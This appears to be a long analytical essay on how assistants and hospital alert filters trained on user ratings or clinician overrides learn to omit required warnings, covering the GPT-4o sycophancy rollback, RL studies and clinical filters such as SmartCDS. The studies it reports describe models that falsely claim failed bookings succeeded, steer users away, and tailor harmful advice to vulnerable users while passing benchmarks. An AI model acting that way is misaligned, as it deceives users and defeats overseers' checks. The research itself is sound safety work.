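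OpenAI's account is more useful for understanding why its checks failed. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

Those positive signals overlapped with the training reward. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the reward. If training makes a model better at pleasing users, the model will usually do better on tests of user satisfaction. A hospital that compared two assistants by prescriber satisfaction could easily choose the one that omitted more warnings.

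OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. These changes would help detect the omission of a required step only if someone had written a test for that step.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is sensible, but training on a signal associated with long-term satisfaction can still produce the wrong behavior. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later, but training on hearts produced a chatbot that tried to end conversations.

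### Simulated users who punish bad news

The most direct demonstration of a model learning to leave out a message comes from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from other language models that played its users. In each round, they counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then retrained the model on both groups.

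In one task, the assistant tries to book something for the user, such as a flight or a restaurant table, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions it. As training went on, the assistant stopped mentioning errors. Instead, it claimed the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the plan (for instance, by raising doubts about the weather in New York), or carried on as though it had never tried to book, perhaps by asking for more details.

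If a travel company required its assistant to report every failed booking, a failure would trigger that step and all three responses would omit it. The traveller would probably discover a false confirmation at the airport. But a request for more details looks like ordinary service, so the traveller might never learn that an attempt had failed. The researchers acknowledge that a booking tool that consistently fails is unrealistic. They wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does.

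They also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. In a therapy setting, most simulated users gave higher ratings to sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to drink, gamble or steal. The notes on these users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on the notes calling them gullible, because a model earns the most reward by treating the two groups differently as long as something distinguishes them.

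A reviewer who reads a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. If 2% of users receive the harmful advice, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of it (0.98^50). The model trained with 2% of such users also scored about the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that trigger its behaviour. In the invented hospital, the cue might be the identity of a prescriber who complains about warnings, which a test with fictional prescribers would not include.

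*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated part of this work with 11 models of up to 14 billion weights. It adapted three of the earlier settings and made half of the users vulnerable. It did not include the booking task, so the finding about hidden errors still comes only from the original study.

Targeted harm appeared again, but it depended heavily on the setting. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm (on a scale from −1 to 1). When users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Telling the general chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between larger size and greater harm. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that larger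 models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but are also better at detecting that a user wants approval.

Safety training, not model size, protected against harm in the therapy setting. Two mid-sized models without that training did about as much harm as the smallest chat models. Safety training makes harmful replies rare, so reinforcement learning has few of them to strengthen.

A strong habit of giving warnings should last longer under some training methods than others. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five responses to each prompt, whereas Williams and colleagues picked the ten best and ten worst from 160 conversations. If an assistant omits a warning once in 1,000 times, five responses have a 0.5% chance of including an omission, while 160 conversations have about a 15% chance. But the habit may be hard to measure before training. Three of the models in the therapy setting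 began with no difference in how they treated the two groups of users, yet ended training far apart.

Eshuijs and colleagues also examined which words the simulated users had rewarded in 15,636 replies to vulnerable users. After accounting for how harmful each reply was, they found that cautious phrases and refusals were associated with lower ratings in all three settings. Advice to see a professional was associated with lower ratings in both advice settings but not in the political one. In the therapy setting, cautious wording had a larger effect on the rating than harmfulness did.

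The users who punished warnings were simulated by a language model whose instructions said that the person wanted encouragement, so this is not direct evidence about real users. A second language model often disagreed with the simulated users' ratings. The simulated users also gave higher ratings to replies that asked questions, whereas the models trained on real thumbs-ups at Meta gave clarifying questions lower scores. This difference is a good reason not to use simulated reactions to predict how prescribers or customers will behave.

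### Repairing the reward

Cursor's repairs to Composer worked because its engineers had found the particular loophole. A more general approach is to stop a high score on one measure from making up for a failure on another. Han and colleagues added the predicted hearts to the scores for helpfulness and safety, so a less helpful reply could still score well if it was predicted to get enough hearts. They suggest that future training could reward hearts only when a reply is already very helpful, but they did not test this.

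A vendor could apply the same idea to a required step by giving credit for user satisfaction only when the assistant has carried out the step. The vendor would also have to penalise omissions, because an omission would otherwise score 0, which is still higher than the average score for a warning.

Long tasks create a further difficulty, because a single mistake hardly affects the final score. Cursor's account of Composer 2.5 gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool, receives an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls. To correct the mistake, Cursor inserts a written hint where it happened, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint makes the wrong call less likely and a valid one more likely. Cursor then trains the model to match those probabilities for that turn only.

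A hospital's vendor could insert a reminder to give the warning when a prescriber orders a listed drug, and train the assistant to respond as if the reminder were always there. This would correct the assistant at the point where it omitted the warning. Cursor has used this method on coding style and on how the model communicates, which suggests that it could also work for warnings. The vendor would still need another way to find the orders that had no warning.

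Williams and colleagues tried two broader repairs, with mixed results. The first was to add general safety examples to the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the repair had worked.

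The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter missed this subtler way of avoiding the error message. A hospital filter that looked for false statements, such as "no interactions found", could similarly let an assistant learn to say nothing about interactions.

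Correcting the reward may also fail to stop a behaviour that has already entered the training conversations. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so that it could not favour them. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The researchers concluded that the model was imitating earlier messages in each conversation, and they began to clean those messages too.

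Missing warnings might persist in the same way, although these studies did not test this. If the hospital's vendor corrected the reward but kept training on conversations from weeks when the assistant had omitted warnings, the assistant could learn from them that an order for a listed drug needs no comment. The vendor would have to add the missing warnings to the old conversations or leave those conversations out of training.

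## Clinical alert systems that learn to stay silent

Hospitals were recording clinicians' reactions to alerts long before anyone trained chatbots on users' ratings, and at least one health system has used those reactions to train a model that decides which alerts to hide. Chen and colleagues built SmartCDS, a filter for shingles-vaccine alerts, in New York. During a six-week pilot, it suppressed more than two-fifths of the alerts. These alerts were reminders rather than mandatory warnings, but the pilot is a rare example of such a filter in use.

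### Override rates

Clinicians override most alerts, but the rate varies widely. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a review of drug alerts that found override rates from 46% to 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. Inpatient orders triggered more than three alerts per drug.

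Clinicians override some alerts much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before, and 4% otherwise. The override rate also varied by specialty, from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology.

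Override rates also vary by type of alert. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports that clinicians overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts in research led by Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital. They overrode 85% of suggestions to substitute a drug from the approved list and 77% of warnings about patients' allergies.

Researchers sometimes treat an overridden alert as a false one. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that between 25% and 66% of its own alerts were true, and compares this favourably with drug-safety systems by assuming that those systems' override rates approximate their false-alert rates. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, because a clinician may override an alert that is duplicated, badly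 timed or about a known exception. Many overrides are surely correct, since *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* judged only 7.3% of the medication alerts it reviewed to be clinically appropriate, but a filter trained on overrides can't separate the correct ones from the mistaken ones.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians with alert fatigue come to override alerts out of habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, explain this habit as a shift from deliberate analysis to quick rules of thumb. On either account, whether a tired clinician dismisses an alert depends partly on how many came before it.

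Researchers discuss alert fatigue far more often than they measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one stated how it measured fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

A high override rate alone doesn't establish fatigue. Ray and colleagues reason that fatigued clinicians would override every type of alert at a similar rate, so large differences between types suggest another cause, such as misjudgement or poor design. They propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. Nobody has yet validated this measure.

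Suppose the invented hospital adds hundreds of reminders elsewhere in its software, and its tired prescribers now heed 3% of interaction warnings instead of 6%. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, the expected reward for showing a warning drops from −0.19 to −0.22, even though the drugs and patients are the same. A filter that learns from overrides could then hide interaction warnings because of fatigue that the other reminders caused.

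Alert fatigue is also the best argument for hiding alerts, since clinicians who see fewer may pay more attention to the rest. SmartCDS is a limited test of that idea.

### How SmartCDS chose which alerts to hide

The shingles alert appeared to 780 clinicians during 327,737 visits between January 2017 and March 2019. They responded in some way 16% of the time and ordered the vaccine 5% of the time. Individual response rates ranged from 0% to 92%, so Chen and colleagues built their model largely around each clinician's own history.

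The model's inputs included the clinician's specialty, role and number of recent visits, and how often that clinician had responded to shingles alerts in the past month and over a longer period. They also included the patient's demographics and previous alert responses and vaccine orders for that patient. The training label was positive if the clinician interacted with the alert or ordered the vaccine at that visit.

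That label records what the clinician did rather than whether the patient needed the care. If two patients of the same age are equally due for a vaccine, but one has a doctor who opens most alerts and the other has a doctor who opens none, the model will probably score the second patient's alert much lower.

The model predicted clinicians' behaviour very well. Its AUC was 0.919, which means that it scores a randomly chosen alert that drew a response higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team used the model to rank 12,980 past alerts, and clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 in the lower half (99.77%). The team estimated that hiding this half would reduce vaccine orders by about 1%, and agreed on the 50% cut-off with clinical staff.

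Once SmartCDS was in use, its daily retraining also reset the cut-off for the next day's appointments. The team exempted patients' first primary-care visits, and the software could not yet handle walk-in visits.

The cut-off moves every day and is meant to hide half of the alerts. If all the clinicians became more responsive, the scores would rise, but so would the cut-off, and the target would still be half. The daily rule doesn't limit how many useful responses are lost, so the reassuring 99.77% could get worse without the filter hiding any fewer alerts.

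### What the pilot could rule out

Chen and colleagues turned the filter on and off in alternate weeks, for three weeks each. It suppressed 43.7% of the potential alerts.

| Weekly average | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 6,123.7 | 3,541.0 |
| Alerts with a response | 1,162.3 | 1,118.3 |
| Vaccine orders | 331.3 | 326.3 |
| Standard deviation of orders | 5.1 | 23.6 |

They conclude that orders remained stable, because the difference of five a week was not statistically significant (*P* = .38). But a comparison of three weeks with three can miss a large effect. The standard error of the difference is

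√(5.1²/3 + 23.6²/3) ≈ 13.9 orders a week

Welch's method, which also reproduces the published *P* value, gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 60 orders a week to a gain of about 50. The interval extends about four standard errors either way because there are so few weeks of data and orders vary so unequally with the filter on and off. Assuming equal variation narrows it to between a loss of 44 and a gain of 34.

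The pilot therefore doesn't rule out a loss of 60 orders a week, which is 18% of the total, or about 3,100 a year. The best estimate is still a loss of only 1.5%, or one order for every 517 fewer alerts shown, which agrees well with the earlier simulation. The true loss is probably small, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the simulation. If the weekly variation stayed the same and the two averages turned out equal, the team would need about eleven weeks in each condition to rule out a 5% loss.

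Another of the pilot's measures would have improved even if many patients had missed a vaccine. Chen and colleagues report that the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the number of orders divided by the number of alerts that led to no order, rose from 5.7% to 10.1%. If orders had fallen by 60 a week, the ratio would still have risen to 8.3%, because the filter removed so many ignored alerts.

The results also contain no evidence that hiding alerts freed clinicians to attend to the rest. The response rate rose from 19% to 32% because there were fewer alerts to ignore, while the number of responses fell slightly. This is a weak test of the fatigue argument, though. The shingles alert sat in a side tab, and by 2018 the health system had 107 other alerts that interrupted clinicians, so hiding half of the shingles alerts for a week at a time would do little to reduce fatigue.

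Chen and colleagues infer that the profile of patients offered the vaccine didn't change, because the profile of clinicians who accepted alerts didn't change. That inference is doubtful because the filter mostly hides alerts from clinicians who rarely accept them. Any loss would fall on those clinicians' patients, while the profile of clinicians who often accept alerts would stay much the same. The team planned to check this in later work, and could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden alerts.

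### Limits on what a filter may miss

A hospital can instead limit how many useful alerts the filter may miss, and let it hide only as many alerts as that limit allows. For a filter developed with medication alerts from the University of Utah, physicians and pharmacists agreed in advance that it must miss fewer than 1% of the alerts that clinicians would accept. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a test on past data, this filter could have hidden 294,871 alerts, or 54.1%, while missing 430 that clinicians had accepted.

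This is a better design than a fixed share, because if clinicians started accepting more alerts, the filter would have to hide fewer. But the limit protects only accepted alerts. In the invented hospital, a 1% limit would let the filter hide about one accepted alert every 12 days, and any number of the 940 that prescribers dismiss each week. Some of those dismissed alerts might have prompted a prescriber to order a blood test. The limit also counts every accepted alert equally, whether it warned of a rash or a fatal bleed.

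How many useful alerts a hospital can accept losing depends on what happens when one is not shown. In *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied 60,399 alerts at eight hospitals that told clinicians they were ordering a duplicate laboratory test. Their model could have avoided more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 extra tests. That loss is a far greater share of the hidden alerts than in the other designs.

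| Design, tested on past data | Alerts hidden | Share of hidden alerts that clinicians had acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Utah medication filter | 294,871 | 0.15% |
| SmartCDS simulation | 6,490 | 0.23% |
| Duplicate-test filter (Baron and colleagues) | more than 1,900 | up to about 10% |

An unnecessary blood test is a nuisance and an expense, so a 10% loss may be acceptable there. The same loss would be much more worrying for drug-interaction warnings.

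Baron and colleagues also found that clinicians were less likely to comply when the patient's previous result had been abnormal. An abnormal result is often a sensible reason to repeat a test, so here the clinicians' reactions contained useful information about the patients. But compliance also varied with clinicians' habits, and a model that predicts compliance will use both the patient information and the habits.

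### Letting people judge the suggestions

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Liu and colleagues used clinicians' reactions to alerts to suggest changes to the alert rules, and people then reviewed the suggestions. They trained a model on nearly three million alerts, of which clinicians had accepted 12.3%, and converted its predictions into plain conditions. For example, clinicians rarely accept a breast-cancer screening alert for a patient in a hospice, so one suggestion was to stop showing the alert for these patients.

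After screening out weak candidates, the team had 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that hospital staff had already made, and clinicians endorsed another 20. Together, these 96 would have removed 9.3% of the alerts. Two alerts, a prompt to confirm that a patient has arrived in bed and a notice that the list of home medications is incomplete, account for 92% of that reduction. The method was useful even at a hospital that reviewed its alerts every month, because staff had not thought of 22% of the helpful changes.

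The suggestions that clinicians rejected show the danger of applying such a model automatically. One would have stopped showing a suicide-risk alert to staff logged in under a particular behavioural-health department. A clinician replied that the department had no bearing on whether the alert was appropriate, and that the low acceptance might call for retraining the staff. Another would have ended one hospital's reminders to record children's weights, and again the reviewer recommended looking at staff education. The model had correctly identified where staff ignored the alerts, but an automatic filter could have hidden the alerts there without correcting the poor practice.

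A third case involved something close to a required step. Vanderbilt's software prompts clinicians to prescribe naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, to patients at risk. The prompt states that Tennessee law requires clinicians to offer it. The model suggested dropping the prompt when a patient was only getting a refill. A hospital committee discussed this several times and had mixed opinions, but kept the prompt because of the law. Its recorded comment describes the law as strongly encouraging naloxone rather than requiring it. The decision depended on someone knowing about the law, which could not be inferred from clinicians' reactions to the prompt. The study's 9.3% reduction nonetheless includes 8,998 naloxone prompts.

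Liu and colleagues suggest that software vendors could let users accept such suggestions directly and have the system adjust the rules automatically. That would save a lot of work, but reviewers might approve suggestions as hastily as clinicians dismiss alerts.

### Trials and recent designs

Few hospitals have put learned filters into use and reported the results. In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found ten studies published by May 2023. Only two had put their alerts into hospital practice, and none had tested its model on data from outside the original setting. Alruwaili and colleagues reviewed work up to March 2024 and found that filters which learn individual prescribers' responses had shown promise at single sites. They found no multisite randomised trial that measured whether such filters, or other remedies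 for alert fatigue, reduced injuries from drugs. Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced that Liu's team was considering a multisite study of how using machine learning to improve alerts affects patient care.

*SmartAlert* (April Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that doesn't learn from dismissals. It discourages repeat laboratory tests when it predicts that the result will be stable, and was evaluated in a randomised pilot covering 9,270 admissions. Whether a result is stable depends on the patient's blood, so a doctor who dismisses the alert out of irritation doesn't teach the model that the alert was wrong. The 2026 study of false allergy alerts similarly checks the patient's record for evidence that they tolerate the drug. Both designs can make mistakes, but neither has a built-in tendency to hide alerts that clinicians dislike.

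Even a filter that doesn't learn can hide the wrong alerts. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts for a period. When *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled this muting with data from one health system, the AUC of the sepsis predictor fell to 0.53, little better than chance. This is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms early on. Muting those alarms also hides the later alerts, which come when treatment is urgent.

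### Suppression bias

Clinicians may also override an alert because its advice is difficult to follow. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an assistant recommends that 50 primary-care clinicians start a patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a heart failure drug that reduces hospital admissions for the condition by about 26%. Of these clinicians, 35 have little experience with the drug and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead, while the other 15 accept the recommendation.

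When 70% of clinicians choose referral over the drug, a model that counts every response equally learns that referral is better and stops recommending the drug, even though the recommendation was right and the clinicians needed help to carry it out. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. It could do more damage than a personal filter like SmartCDS, which mainly hides alerts from the clinicians who ignore them. A model that pools everyone's responses would also withdraw the recommendation from the 15 clinicians who were willing to follow it.

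To avoid this, a system would need the clinician's reason for overriding the recommendation. Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of override, each of which should change a different part of the system.

| Type | Reason for the override | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | Its information about patients |
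| Judgement | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | Its estimate of which action is best |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing, and it should leave the case out of training |
| Protocol | A local protocol takes precedence | Its information about local rules |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | Its estimate of that clinician's capability |

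Separating these types could reverse what a system learns. Suppose only 150 of the invented hospital's 940 weekly dismissals express real disagreement with the warning. If the vendor trained only on those 150 and the 60 heeded warnings, the acceptance rate would be 29% instead of 6%, which is above the 25% threshold for showing the warning under Cursor's illustrative reward.

A dismissal click doesn't show which type of dismissal it is. Singh and colleagues would infer the type from what the clinician did instead, how that clinician and others had responded in similar cases, and any reason the clinician gave. But clinicians often give no reason, as with 37.7% of overrides in the two Saudi hospitals. The categories also fit recommendations better than warnings, because a dismissed warning may still have been useful.

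### Giving some clinicians more weight

The second part of the proposal is to give more weight to clinicians who are better able to judge the recommendation. Each clinician has a capability score κ, between 0 and 1, for each area of medicine. The weight of that clinician's responses in training is

β₀ + β₁κ

where β₀ is the weight that everyone receives and β₁ determines how much capability adds. Singh and colleagues give the inexperienced clinicians a κ of about 0.2 but leave β₀ and β₁ open, and the result depends on them. Suppose the 15 experienced clinicians have a κ of 0.9, and β₀ is 1. If β₁ is also 1, the two groups have weights of 1.2 and 1.9. Overrides then make up 60% of the total weight, and the model still drops the recommendation. If β₁ is 5, the weights are 2 and 5.5, overrides make up 46%, and the model keeps it. The break-even value of β₁ is about 3.1.

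The same weights can cause the opposite error. If the 15 experienced clinicians override a correct recommendation out of a habit they all learned in training, and the other 35 follow it, overrides make up 30% of a simple count and the model keeps the recommendation. With β₁ at 5, they make up 54% of the weighted total and the model drops it. Singh and colleagues call this *amplification bias* and acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent it. They recommend comparing the model with clinical guidelines, other sites and patients' outcomes.

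The capability scores are also hard to estimate. The proposed method alternates between scoring clinicians by how well the current model predicts their choices and retraining the model with the new weights. If the model already wrongly favours referral, clinicians who refer will score highly and reinforce the error. To guard against this, Singh and colleagues would start with scores based on credentials and experience, and reject a final model whose preferred actions were associated with worse patient outcomes. That check would need careful causal analysis, because clinicians may refer their sickest patients, who would do worse anyway.

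For a vendor that can't build all of this, they suggest at least weighting overrides by credentials or experience and watching whether the system's recommendations shift towards easier actions. In the invented hospital, the vendor could check whether the assistant still showed warnings that call for a complicated change of treatment as often as those that call only for a lower dose. Weighting overrides might not help there, because experienced prescribers may be the quickest to dismiss a warning they have seen many times.

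The researchers who proposed suppression bias report that in a live deployment for patients with chronic diseases, recommendations "gradually disappeared" because the clinicians who overrode them lacked the capability to carry them out. This is a first-hand account of something very close to a learned omission, but the researchers don't say how many recommendations disappeared, how quickly, whether any patient was worse off, or how they ruled out other reasons for the overrides. They work for Altitude, the company behind the paper, and their experience comes from a single platform. They say they are testing the framework's predictions and will publish the results separately.

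## What the records stop showing once a step is gone

When an assistant learns to omit a warning, most of the figures a hospital tracks improve. Suppose the invented hospital's assistant drops the 400 warnings a week that prescribers are least likely to heed, and that they would have heeded four of them. Suppose also that the omitted warnings would have prevented as much harm as the rest do.

| Weekly figure | All warnings shown | 400 omitted |
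|---|---|---|
| Warnings heeded | 60 | 56 |
| Warnings dismissed | 940 | 544 |
| Acceptance rate | 6% | 9.3% |
| Performance rate | 100% | 60% |
| Serious harms prevented | 2 | 1.2 |

The acceptance rate rises by more than half. Prescribers finish their orders sooner and have less to complain about. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, the assistant's weekly score improves from −190 to −94. Prescribers heed four fewer warnings a week, a drop small enough to pass for normal variation. The last two rows get much worse, but an ordinary dashboard includes neither, because the performance rate requires a count of triggers and a prevented harm is not recorded.

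A change that reduces alerts can look like a success unless someone also tracks what the alerts were for. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes a redesigned alert at NYU Langone Health that prompts nurses to order flu vaccines. After the redesign, the alert appeared 8.4 times per patient per day, down from 23.1, and compliance with vaccination at discharge fell from 90.8% to 87.7%. The two periods fell in different parts of the year, so the redesign may have had nothing to do with the drop. But the team could see the drop only because it measured vaccination as well as alerts.

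### Why the omission doesn't correct itself

When a prescriber dismisses a useless warning, the system receives that reaction, but it receives nothing when the assistant hides a useful one. Singh and colleagues call this the *no-self-correction problem*. Clinicians can't accept or override a recommendation that the system has stopped making, so the model has "no path to discover it was wrong".

Their example reverses their earlier one, in which clinicians referred too many patients to cardiologists. This time, an organisation has trained its clinicians to refer very few. The clinicians override recommendations to refer, so the system learns to make fewer of them. It then fails to flag a small group of patients who need a cardiologist. Some of them deteriorate, but heart patients often do, and nothing in the record connects the deterioration to the missing recommendation. While the system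 fails these patients, the three usual signs that it is healthy all look good: the override rate is low, the reward model fits its data, and the estimates of clinicians' capability have settled.

Singh and colleagues argue from a hypothetical example and do not measure the effect. Their argument is convincing for a system that learns only from reactions to what it shows. It is weaker when the system omits only some steps, because an assistant that still shows a tenth of its warnings receives some reactions.

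Learning theorists study a simple version of this problem called *apple tasting*. A learner must taste or discard each apple. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) cites an early result on what this costs. Take a learner that always sees the answer, and that tastes at most *M*₊ rotten apples and discards at most *M*₋ good ones. A version of it that sees the answer only after tasting makes, on average, at most

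*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

mistakes over *T* apples. With ten mistakes of each kind and the hospital's 52,000 orders a year, the limit rises from 20 to about 1,450. This is an upper limit, and a real learner may do much better. But the hospital is worse off than the taster in one respect, because a dismissed warning doesn't reveal whether the patient was in danger.

### What reweighting can't recover

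Analysts often use records made under one policy to estimate how well another would have performed, giving extra weight to actions the old policy rarely took. If the assistant shows a certain kind of warning 10% of the time, each warning shown counts as ten. At 1%, each counts as a hundred, and the estimate becomes erratic. If the assistant never shows the warning, the records contain no cases to weight, so analysts can't use this method to estimate how a policy that shows it would have performed.

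In symbols, suppose the old policy π₀ chose action *y* in situation *s* and earned reward *r*, in each of *n* records. The estimated value of a new policy π is the average over those records of

*r* × π(*y* | *s*) / π₀(*y* | *s*)

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that this estimate leaves out whatever reward the new policy would earn from actions the old one never took. The omission remains even with unlimited data, so in their example, where rewards run from −1 to 0, a learner may still choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1.

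In the invented hospital, the 100 most valuable warnings account for 1.2 of the two serious harms prevented each week. If the assistant never showed those 100 and always showed the other 900, the estimate from the reweighted records would be that always warning prevents 0.8 harms a week instead of two, even if the hospital could record every prevented harm. Ten years of records would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

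Sachdeva and colleagues offer several ways to learn despite such gaps, but none suits a required step very well. Forbidding every action that has no records would make the omission permanent. Estimating the missing results from similar cases might work if warnings about one drug resemble warnings about another. They found it particularly effective to allow only policies that rarely take unrecorded actions. That is sensible for recommending films, but in the hospital it would favour assistants that keep omitting the warning.

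A filter with a sharp cut-off leaves slightly more evidence. Near the cut-off, almost identical cases receive different treatment, and *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops an estimator that uses such cases. An analyst could compare vaccine orders for alerts that scored just above and just below the cut-off, since the hospital records the orders either way. That comparison would not help with alerts far below the cut-off.

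### A random holdout

The most direct remedy is a *holdout*, a random share of cases in which the step is carried out regardless of the assistant's decision. With a 5% holdout, the hospital would show the warning for about 50 randomly chosen orders a week. Every kind of order would then have at least a 5% chance of a warning, so no warning would need a weight above 20. Software outside the assistant should make the random choice and log what the assistant would have done, so that the hospital knows which of the 50 warnings appeared only because of the holdout.

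*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses a similar method, called apple tasting, which checks a random sample of the cases it would otherwise skip. It samples each type of action separately because some are much more common than others. The hospital has a similar problem with rare drugs. If prescribers order a drug four times a week, a 5% holdout supplies only about ten cases a year, so that drug needs a larger holdout percentage.

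The holdout restores the missing reactions, but they measure benefit no better than before. Prescribers will dismiss about 47 of the 50 warnings, and a vendor that trains the assistant on those dismissals will reinforce the omission. The hospital needs a better measure. For example, a pharmacist could review each holdout case to judge whether the warning prevented harm.

If the true rate of prevented harm is *p*, the chance that the pharmacist finds none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. This gives the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on an event's rate at about 3/*n* when it has not occurred in *n* cases.

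| Upper bound on the benefit | Cases needed, with no event | Weeks at 50 cases | Weeks at 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 | 15 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 30 | 75 |
| 1 in 2,700 | 8,100 | 162 | 405 |

The last row uses the Weingart panel's estimate of how often real alerts prevented potentially serious injuries. The right-hand column applies if the assistant omits only 40% of its warnings. In that case, about 20 of the 50 weekly cases are warnings it would have omitted, and only those can be used to estimate the harm from the omissions.

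Six weeks without an event is therefore weak reassurance. A warning that prevents serious harm once in 500 cases has a 55% chance of preventing none in 300. If the pharmacist finds one event, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

Comparing actual injuries takes much longer than relying on a pharmacist's judgement. Suppose serious injuries follow 0.3% of orders with a warning and 0.5% without one, and the assistant omits every warning outside the holdout. The hospital needs about 6,400 holdout cases, which take nearly two and a half years to collect, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

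The hospital also has to decide what to randomise. Austrian and colleagues randomised whole clinics in a trial of an alert about smoking, but the groups had different acceptance rates from the start (26% in one and 21% in the other two), so the team had to switch to a more complicated analysis. Randomising individual orders avoids this problem, but the same prescriber gets warnings on some orders and not on others, and may take the absence of a warning to mean that the drugs are safe together. A prescriber who rarely sees warnings may also read them more carefully, so the holdout could make the warnings look more useful than they would be if all 1,000 appeared.

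### Alternating periods

A hospital can measure the effect of the full workload by switching the learned filter on and off for everyone in alternate periods, as Chen and colleagues did with SmartCDS. When the filter is off, prescribers see all 1,000 warnings a week and are as tired of them as they normally would be. The hospital would also collect 1,500 cases in a week and a half instead of thirty weeks.

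That speed is partly an illusion, because all the orders in a week share the same staff, patients and season. The number of periods therefore matters more than the number of orders when comparing the two conditions, which is why the SmartCDS pilot, with three weeks of each condition, left so much uncertainty. A single switch between conditions gives even weaker evidence. With NYU's flu alert, for example, the time of year could explain the change.

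Alternation works best for effects that appear and disappear quickly. An injury that takes three weeks to develop may be counted in the wrong period, and prescribers who have stopped reading warnings may not start again as soon as the filter is turned off. Longer periods reduce both problems but leave fewer periods to compare. The hospital should also keep the assistant's version fixed, because if the assistant keeps learning, the hospital will be testing a different version each time the filter is turned back on.

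### Silent running

Under *silent running*, the original rule still runs and logs every alert it would have fired, but nobody sees the alerts that the learned system withholds. Hospitals mostly use the method before launching an alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* explains that it shows them how often the alert will fire and how accurate it is.

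*Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* (Tan, Durbin and colleagues, 2020) describes three alerts from PRIM-ER, a project to improve palliative care in emergency departments. The alerts identify patients who might benefit from such care. The team ran them silently for four weeks at three sites, and the alerts fired 844 times in about 9,000 encounters, or 9%.

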